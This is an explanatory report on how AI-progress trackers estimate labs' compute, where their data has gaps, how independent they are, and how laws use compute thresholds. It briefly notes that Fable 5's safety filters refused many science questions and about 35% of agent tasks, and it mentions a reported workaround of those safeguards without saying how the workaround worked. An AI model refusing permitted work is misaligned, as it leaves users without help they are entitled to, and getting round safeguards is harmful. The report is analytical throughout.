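OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into H100-equivalents by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. It also allowed a 10% chance that the figures included cooling and other overheads, which would mean fewer chips. The power figures gave 1.74 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, at 506,000 and 384,000.

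The Anthropic figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small, and Epoch AI allowed for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Reported spending suggests a lower figure. Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but 1.4 gigawatts is 74% of OpenAI's capacity. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the difference. However, Epoch AI found about 470,000 H100-equivalents at a single Amazon campus in Indiana built for Anthropic, which makes a total of around a million H100-equivalents plausible.

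The calculation for Google DeepMind starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. About 69% of them, or 3.4 million, were probably running. Google has said that about half its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind's models used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the 3.4 million, or nearly 1.6 million.

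Those two percentages matter more than anything known about the chips. Meta's figure depends on a similar guess, that its AI lab gets about half of the company's computing power. Epoch AI calls that assumption "pretty rough".

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its computing power is in two large data centres near Memphis, and the company has said a good deal about them. Even so, Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000, instead of the 615,000 in the announcement. One uncertainty is whether part of a new cluster was already running on 31 December.

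The data don't show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more computing power. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, OpenAI would have about a 60% chance of being ahead. Epoch AI describes Anthropic as "almost certainly well behind OpenAI". The intervals alone don't justify that much confidence, since they overlap and leave Anthropic nearly a 10% chance of being ahead of OpenAI, but OpenAI's much higher spending supports the claim. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Meta was probably not first, but could have been anywhere from second to fifth.

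The ranking also depends partly on which chips are counted. OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Anthropic's figure includes the equivalent chips at Amazon and Google, because Anthropic pays for them. Epoch AI estimates that including or excluding these chips could change either company's total by 10% to 25%.

In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The September estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million that would have been running if chips take three months to install, but 51% of the 12 million if they take six. Whether the five developers' share is below half therefore depends on the installation delay, on which there is little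 data.

The ranking may have changed during 2026. In May, Anthropic (third in the table) began renting the older Memphis data centre of SpaceX (fifth), gaining the use of about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing 4-fold per year, compared with 3-fold for OpenAI.

Estimates of a developer's total computing power also give an upper limit on the size of an undisclosed training run. If OpenAI had used all 1.74 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, at the 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second assumed earlier for Grok 4, it could have done 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. OpenAI needed much of this capacity to serve users and do research, but a run of Grok 4's estimated size would have taken only about a twelfth of it.

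### How much goes into final training runs

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about equally between serving users and research, which includes training. Most of the research half probably did not go into the models OpenAI released. Before a final training run, developers try out ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models they never release.

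Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three companies. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending on computing when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the training compute of the models that each company had released, converted it to dollars using assumed utilisation and rental prices, and divided by the disclosed spending. They compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI:

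| Company | Research spending on computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The finding that final runs take a minority is probably correct, because it would hold even if the estimates had large errors. The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, and for one of them, Hailuo 02, Denain and Wu could narrow the training cost only to between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's. Z.ai's share may be too high, because the company disclosed only what it paid outside providers for computing, not the cost of its own machines.

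These are also shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments fail, wait for staff and leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned final run does, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the leaders can skip much of this experimentation by copying what already works. If so, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle the question.

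A model's training compute can be a poor guide to the total compute used to develop it. Epoch AI believes GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

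## What the trackers miss

Some gaps in the trackers' data exist because developers keep information secret or don't let outsiders use a model. Others exist because testing is expensive or research takes months to publish. Each cause needs a different remedy, and the gaps don't all skew the data in the same direction.

### Training compute that developers keep secret

More than 50 models in Epoch AI's September table of ECI scores came out after Grok 4 and scored higher, yet Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch AI knew of. Some of the newer models may have needed less compute than Grok 4, just as GPT-5's final run probably needed less than GPT-4.5's, but outsiders can't tell for most of the leading ones.

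The leading companies are the most secretive. Every record-setting model in the September table came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI's list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, includes 19 models from those three companies. Eight of the 19 have no estimate of training compute, and none has a high-precision one. The list's nine high-precision estimates are all for models from other developers, including Meta and xAI.

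The gap widened when developers began releasing reasoning models. The September table names ten earlier record-setting models that did not reason before answering, and eight of them share a name with a model that has an estimate on the list. Those estimates came mostly from benchmark scores, a method that doesn't work for reasoning models. The reasoning models o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each set a record between December 2024 and April 2025, but all three are listed without an estimate. The developers would have to publish the figure or enough details to calculate it, because more testing wouldn't help.

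If the estimate for Grok 4 is about right, missing runs can make the top of the compute record look too low, but not too high. They may also make growth since 2025 look too slow. Because of these gaps, researchers who study how capability depends on compute rely mostly on data from developers behind the leaders. That could bias their results in either direction, depending on whether the leaders train more or less efficiently than everyone else.

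Developers can withhold more than compute figures. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Gringras and Salahshoor, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, report that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 40 between the two most recent editions. This suggests that developers have become more secretive, although the average could also have fallen because the transparency index covered different companies or used stricter criteria.

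### Claude Fable 5: three days of public access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the evening of 12 June, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was switching the model off for all customers. The government had ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

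Trackers that relied on public access therefore had about three days to test the model before losing access for nearly three weeks. Artificial Analysis disclosed in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic had given it access before the launch. A tracker without that early access could have missed the model altogether if the order had stayed in force.

Epoch AI published a score for Fable 5 while the model was unavailable. In June the news site ProPakistani reported that Fable 5 ranked first of 198 models on the ECI with 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. That early score held up well. Both models had gained about 1.5 points by Epoch AI's September table, probably more because of changes to the scale than new information about Fable 5.

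Having access did not solve every problem, because Fable 5's protective filters blocked many questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. As *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes, the testing company Vals AI published one set of results with Claude Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and another that counted them as failures:

| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals counted as failures |
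|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

The overall score hardly changed, but the science score dropped from nearly the best to far below those of many older models. Counting refusals as failures therefore makes Fable 5 appear to know much less science than it does.

The filters also affected Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for agents, where Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It passed 22.8% of those it completed by itself, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. Scores that include Opus 4.8's work therefore probably understate Fable 5's ability.

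The filters can also change. To end the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported way around its safeguards more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the filter also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, so coding results from early June may be slightly too high for the version that returned in July.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required customers to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private questions. Testing a closed model normally means sending the questions to its developer. Exempting testers from the storage rule would solve this problem.

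### Models that only selected customers can use

Epoch AI's September table includes neither Mythos 5 nor its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 never had a public release like Fable 5's. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

Mythos Preview does have a score on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, because a model with enough cybersecurity results can get one even without a general score. Mantell and Stewart list it at 165, ahead of another April model, GPT-5.5, at 162. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests. METR also estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon, so the model is missing from only some of the public data.

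Vulnerability disclosures also give indirect evidence of what restricted models can do. Mantell and Stewart report that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview to look for such flaws, so the model probably contributed. The count doesn't measure how much, because other AI models can find vulnerabilities too and organisations may have searched harder after Anthropic's announcement.

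Other models reach selected users first and the public later. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and released it publicly on 13 October. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also had a restricted period, because of the US government.

Delays this short hardly affect the published scores. The highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points per year since the first reasoning models, so a two-week delay hides about half a point of progress. If a company kept a typical record-setting model to itself for six months, the highest published score would be about 7 points too low. A constant delay keeps the highest published score below that of the best existing model, but it doesn't change the measured rate of progress. If companies start holding models back for longer, progress will look slower than it is.

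Trackers can't estimate how far behind they are, because a company doesn't have to announce a model it uses only internally. Testing agreements that cover unreleased models would help, but only if someone publishes the results. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* reports that in June US officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations. Withholding results leaves the public with less information but doesn't bias the record in any known direction, because an unpublished evaluation could show that a model is stronger or weaker than people think.

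### Testing costs and small models

Running one benchmark on one model can cost thousands of dollars. Artificial Analysis (2026) paid about $2,200 to run Humanity's Last Exam on Fable 5. Running the whole Intelligence Index on Claude Fable 5.2 costs at least $16,000 at list prices for the max effort setting alone.

More realistic tests also take more time, from people or machines. Researchers gave six models one attempt at each of 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own offices, which produced 66 pieces of work to mark. In MirrorCode, models may write code for weeks. Testing all 198 models in the June version of the ECI this way would be impractical, so the tests most like real work usually cover only a few of the best models.

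Smaller models get less attention. The September ECI table includes more than 30 models from 2023 and 2024 whose names give a size below 10 billion parameters. It has none from 2025 or 2026, and the smallest size in any name from those years is 20 billion, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Some models without a size in their name, such as GPT-5 nano, may be smaller.

Developers still make weak models, but few of the recent ones are in the table. The lowest score is 87 among models released in 2024, 128 for 2025 and 142 for 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than the best score of 2023. Averaging all the models from each year would therefore greatly exaggerate how fast the typical model has improved. The trend for the best models doesn't have this problem, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier.

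Artificial Analysis fills part of the gap. In November it gave Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20 on its Intelligence Index, where the leading model had 65. The score is useful to people who want to run a model cheaply on their own hardware, for whom the top-ten ranking has little relevance.

### Other languages, media and old benchmarks

The Intelligence Index consists mainly of English text. If models are generally better in English than in a user's own language, the index will overstate how well they perform for that user. The effect on rankings is harder to predict, since a developer may have trained its model unusually well in one language.

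Cost is one obstacle to wider coverage. If every run of a translated Humanity's Last Exam cost $2,200, testing ten models in ten languages would cost $220,000. Translation would cost extra, and experts would have to check that the questions were still correct and equally difficult.

Image and video generators lack standard benchmarks, and Epoch AI found that the quality of their output can be a poor guide to their training compute. The image generator Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025, although its developer probably didn't have the hardware for a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI also could not rule out that the video generators Kling and Seedance were trained with more compute than that. Records of training compute for image and video generators could therefore be too high or too low.

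Artificial Analysis measures some visual and physical skills in separate tests that don't count toward its main index, the Intelligence Index. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led that index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher at building interactive 3D scenes (1318 to 1271) and on an early robotics benchmark (79 to 75). Leaving such skills out of the index can therefore favour either model, and the separate test is more useful to someone who needs 3D scenes.

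Results on old benchmarks also have gaps, because trackers rarely pay to run a test that the best models have saturated. They would therefore not notice if a new model was worse at something older models did well.

Adding new benchmarks creates the reverse problem. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch AI added nine in June and another 13 by early July, seven of which feed into the ECI. Few old models are likely to have results on them, and outsiders can't test a closed model after its developer withdraws it. With fewer tests shared between old and new models, comparisons across years become less certain, though not biased in a known direction. Testing each closed model on a wide range of benchmarks while it is still available would help. Open-weight models are easier to test later because people who have downloaded them can keep running them.

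### How far academic studies lag behind

Trackers can add a model within days of its release, but academic studies take much longer to appear, and many test models that are already outdated. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a large research catalogue for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 that mentioned language models. An AI model used the titles and abstracts to identify 18,574 that had tested named models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

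For 12,668 papers, the researchers could compare the ECI score of the best model tested in each paper with that of the best model available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it widened by about 4 points per year.

A gap of that size can change a study's conclusion. Suppose the best available model would score 50% on a benchmark. A model 10.45 points lower on the ECI would be expected to score 10% if the benchmark's slope were as steep as ARC-AGI's, and 30% if it were as gentle as WeirdML's.

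The exact size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of the test. For the rest, the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the tests actually took place earlier, fewer strong models existed at the time and the true gap was smaller. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Those papers may also come from more careful researchers who choose better models, so the typical gap could be anywhere between the two figures.

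Vague model names also add uncertainty, though much less than the missing test dates. In the main analysis, a paper that named its model only as "ChatGPT" counted as a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though its authors may have used a newer model. When Gringras and Salahshoor used the date to interpret the name, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

Readers face a larger gap than the researchers did, because models keep improving before a paper is published. At 14 ECI points per year, a 180-day delay adds about 7 points to the gap. A typical paper's best model would then be roughly 10 to 17 points behind the leader at publication.

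Faster progress could widen the gap even if researchers' habits stayed the same. If researchers always used year-old models, the gap would have been about 6 points when the ECI was rising by 6 points per year, and 14 points at the recent pace. But Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate study of 11,628 medical papers that measured the models' age instead of their capability and also found a growing lag. Faster progress on the ECI is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least in medicine.

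Publication delays are only one cause. In 4,014 papers, researchers tested a model when a stronger one from the same family was already available, which is like testing GPT-4o mini but not GPT-4o. Many papers also didn't report important settings. Of 524 full-text papers on models that could reason before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on.

Despite this, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. These studies probably make current AI look less capable than it is, especially when they report that AI can't do something. The audit doesn't show that any particular conclusion is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the experiments with newer models, which might fail too. It is unknown whether findings about bias or other harms make current AI look better or worse than it is, since a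 more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such tests, and want funders to pay for access to better models, which would help researchers who can't afford the leading ones. The checklist wouldn't speed up journals, but readers who knew the exact model, settings and test date could look up how much the leading models had improved since the test.

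## How independent the trackers are

The trackers are separate from the companies whose models they measure, but they all rely on those companies for something. How much this matters depends on who pays the tracker, who gives it access to models, who owns the test questions and who can stop it from publishing.

| Tracker | Who pays | Who grants access | Who owns the questions | Who can stop publication |
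|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly one donor, plus clients | Developers | Various owners, including OpenAI for FrontierMath | No outsider, for FrontierMath scores |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and clients, which can include developers | Developers, sometimes before launch | A mix of its own and others' | Clients, for private tests |
| Arena | Investors, developers and other companies | Developers, often before release | Visitors write them | Developers, by not releasing the version tested |
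| METR | Donors | Developers, sometimes before release | Mostly METR | Developers, if an agreement gives them approval |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Developers, under voluntary agreements | A mix of their own and others' | Their governments |

### Epoch AI's donors and clients

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The stated amounts since 2022 total about $50 million, 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. A single grant in October 2026 was worth $22.7 million. Coefficient Giving has no model in the rankings, but a funder this dominant can influence which subjects Epoch AI studies. For example, it gave $2.74 million specifically for the data-centre tracker.

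Several AI developers are clients of Epoch AI, though none are among its donors. Epoch AI lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, as well as with the EU AI Office, the British science ministry and investment firms. The list includes Epoch AI's evaluation of models for xAI in 2025, for example, but it does not give the amounts clients paid and may leave out projects under $30,000.

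Before taking on a project, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it could publish. It prefers work with public results but makes exceptions, such as for advice to governments on sensitive subjects. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, reasoning that any gains would come when its work matters most. Epoch therefore has a financial interest in some of the companies whose chip sales or AI revenue it estimates, or in their competitors.

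Google DeepMind has a closer connection to the ECI. It funded the 2025 paper that introduced the method, and members of its AGI Safety & Alignment team helped write the paper. Epoch AI, which publishes the code, describes the index as an independent product to which it has full rights. The results do not obviously favour Google, whose highest model was tenth in the September table. Artificial Analysis also ranked Google behind Anthropic and OpenAI that month.

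### FrontierMath: who knew about OpenAI's role

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI agreed to pay for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set whose solutions Epoch AI would hold back. Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement.

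Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but did not receive it in time. The announcement did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25% on the benchmark, and a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The paper still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

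That became widely known in January 2025, after the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* reported that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* puts their number at more than 60. Epoch AI had told them to keep the problems confidential and not to discuss them by email, so they had reason to assume that no AI company would see the problems.

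Some critics in the discussion said that contributors might have refused to take part if they had known. Others worried that OpenAI, even without training on the problems, could use them to test many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raised the score. Other developers couldn't do this, because OpenAI was the only AI company with access. One commenter objected only to the secrecy, not to the funding or the access.

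Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the partnership. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics asked for a written agreement, though one contributor pointed out that compliance would be hard to check in any case.

Besiroglu also cited a held-out set that OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote around the same time that the set was still in development and that Epoch AI had not yet verified OpenAI's 25% score. Glazer personally believed the score was genuine.

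The contract explains only part of the secrecy. In its later clarification, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name the company. It had told some contributors, but it hadn't done so systematically.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish the same information for each benchmark. It also completed the held-out set. Tier 4 is better protected than Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has all the problems in Tiers 1–3 and lacks only the solutions to the held-out ones, which its own mathematicians or models could work out.

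Epoch AI can test any model on the problems OpenAI commissioned and publish the result. It can't share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, which keeps most mathematicians from checking them for errors like those Epoch AI corrected in June 2026.

### Selling services to the companies in the rankings

Artificial Analysis sells data and advice, mainly to companies choosing AI products. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription at $417 per user per month, billed yearly. Large organisations can also buy workshops, custom benchmarks and forecasts of the market for computing power. It offers AI developers private benchmarking and help launching models. AI Engineer's *AI benchmarking and evaluation* names Friedman, who paid for the FrontierMath pilot, and Daniel Gross as seed investors in the company.

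Under Artificial Analysis' independence policy, developers can't pay for results, changes in methodology or a place on the site. They can still become valuable customers, so the company has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Any favouritism would be easiest to hide in decisions with no single right answer, such as how much weight to give a benchmark. Artificial Analysis publishes the weights and scores, so outsiders can calculate which developers gain from a change in the weights.

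Arena depends more directly on developers. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led Arena's October funding round, which valued the company at $3.1 billion. Arena's paid service, introduced in September 2025, lets developers and other companies test models with its users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) puts Arena's annualised revenue at $30 million in December 2025 and $100 million in June 2026.

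The investment-research firm Sacra infers from this rapid growth that the early revenue came from a few leading developers and large companies. Arena charges customers by how much testing they do, so it earns more when a developer tests more versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised such private testing before Arena introduced the paid service.

Sacra also sees a commercial reason for Arena to stay neutral, since Arena's service would lose value if developers thought rankings were for sale. This is a good reason not to sell scores outright, but a weaker reason to refuse rules that happen to suit large customers. Dave and colleagues compare such arrangements with those of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies took payment from the companies whose debt they rated, although they too needed a reputation for neutrality.

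Arena rejected the charge of preferential treatment, saying that any developer could submit as many versions as it had capacity to test. In early 2025 it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which it said was two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Equal rules like this still favour developers that can afford to build and test many versions.

Arena tightened its rules after a dispute over Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to Arena's voters, different from the one it released for download. Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 head-to-head results for public review and added the downloadable version to the site.

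Under Arena's policy, updated on 30 April 2026, a developer that wants a score published before release must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. If the developer misses the deadline or releases a different model, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. These rules address swapped models, but a developer can still test several versions and release the one that did best.

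A platform's owner can also change. In September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion (Nusca, *It's official*, Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and several leaderboards, and Epoch AI has used its download counts to search for large models. Nvidia has released more than 500 models there, so it would own a platform that compares its models with competitors'. It promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and not to require Nvidia chips, but its announcement includes no specific commitments about how it would run the leaderboards.

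### METR and the government institutes

METR relies on donations. In 2025 it said that it did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it did accept free access to models and computing credits. Early access is also valuable, and METR's findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 depended on it.

Early access can come with restrictions. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this condition and said it did not apply to its other published reports. Readers could allow for OpenAI's influence, but they couldn't tell what changes, if any, OpenAI had asked METR to make.

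According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR has since published an account of how it protects confidential information and has helped launch the AI Evaluator Forum. Dave and colleagues note that the forum has proposed minimum conditions for independent testing. These cover access to models, payments that depend on the result, and when evaluators should withdraw because of a conflict of interest.

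The government institutes are funded by taxpayers, so they don't need developers' money, but their access to unreleased models rests on voluntary agreements. A developer that disliked its results could decline to take part next time. The institutes also depend on their governments, which may prefer some results, for example because they want domestic companies to look strong. In the United States, officials also control publication, and in June 2026 they told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

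### Do the safeguards work?

Trackers would be less useful if they avoided developers altogether. Anthropic gave Artificial Analysis early access to Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark for which Epoch AI had sought other funding. But a tracker that expects to need such access or funding again has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks it to be.

The documented problems were undisclosed funding in the FrontierMath case and a misleading submission in the Llama 4 case, not a tracker changing a score to please a developer. Comparing trackers with different sources of income offers some protection against such favouritism. In November, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as their top two models. Favouritism towards one tracker's client is unlikely to explain that agreement, though both trackers depend on the same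 companies for access to models.

Published data and code also let outsiders check a tracker's work. Epoch AI lets anyone download and reuse its data. Questions from users about Llama 4 led Arena to release the voting results and tighten its rules.

Held-out questions can reveal tuning only if there are enough of them. If a model solved about half the problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, its scores on the held-out problems and the rest would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

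Keeping questions private can also have side effects. Dave and colleagues explored these by simulating an AI market over 40 monthly rounds. Language models made decisions for six AI developers, a regulator and several funders, while 51 groups of customers followed fixed rules. For each of 13 benchmarks, they compared the published scores with how well the models met the needs of the customers the benchmark suited best.

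When the researchers made all the benchmarks private, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on ten but widened on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The private questions tested a slightly different mix of skills from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mainly tested medical knowledge, but its private version gave more weight to general reasoning, which the developers had improved more because other benchmarks rewarded it, so scores rose without any benefit to customers. This pattern disappeared when the private questions tested the same skills as the public ones.

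The researchers chose how the private questions would differ, so the simulation can't show how often real benchmarks have this problem. It does suggest checking that private and public questions test the same skills. The same check matters for FrontierMath, because harder withheld problems could also cause a score gap.

Dave and colleagues also simulated an evaluator that sells extra submissions and early information about new benchmarks. In the two runs where language models made the decisions, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Market concentration fell slightly in those runs and rose slightly in 30 simpler ones, but neither change was statistically reliable. The researchers have outlined but not run a simulation of benchmark sponsorship, with FrontierMath as the real-world example.

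## How governments and developers use the data

In the European Union, California and New York, a developer's legal duties can depend on how much computing power it used to train a model. US officials use an index much like the ECI to estimate how far Chinese models are behind American ones. Anthropic uses a private version of the ECI to check whether its models are improving faster than before.

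### Compute thresholds in three laws

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause. Because regulators can't easily test every model for such abilities, the EU presumes under *Article 51* that a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

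California and New York set the line ten times higher:

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Who has the heaviest duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | Any developer with a model classed as a systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | Developers that also have revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> | Large developers, as in California | January 2027 |

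Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mainly a disclosure law. Developers must report certain safety incidents, and large developers must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Among other conditions, the original bill required a model's training compute to have cost more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped this test and copied the scope of California's law. Outsiders would have found a cost test hard to apply because training costs are so uncertain.

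Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 is above the European threshold and below the American ones. It estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took between 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so that model could be above or below the American thresholds.

In the EU, developers have had to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 for new models, but have until August 2027 for models released before August 2025. Most of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP have the later deadline. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in 2026 to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. European Parliament Research's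 *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models.

### How developers must count

The European Commission (2025) explains the calculation in guidelines that are not legally binding but that it uses as the basis for enforcement. Before starting the main training run, a developer estimates how much compute the model will need in total. If the estimate is above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. If it is below the threshold, the developer must keep monitoring the total, because later training counts towards the same model.

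The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, but there are exceptions:

| Included | Not included |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Testing the model |
| Generating private artificial training data, even if the developer discards most of it | Generating artificial data that is publicly available |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new one reuses | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new one learns from |
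| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

A tracker's figure can therefore differ from the legal one even when both are correct. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the main run, 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> to generate private training data and 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> for fine-tuning. The legal total is 1.03 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just above the threshold. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately, so its main figure would be below the threshold.

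Developers may calculate compute from their hardware or from the model's size and training data, the two main methods Epoch AI also uses. They can choose any method if they believe the result is within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions.

Developers can meet that standard more easily than outsiders because they can measure how fast their chips ran. In one of its worked examples, the European Commission assumes that chips ran at 50% of their theoretical speed and calculates 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. At 30% of theoretical speed, which is also normal for a large run, the result would be about 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, or 40% lower. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the exact training time could still miss the 30% margin by misjudging how fast the chips ran.

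### A model estimated at 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

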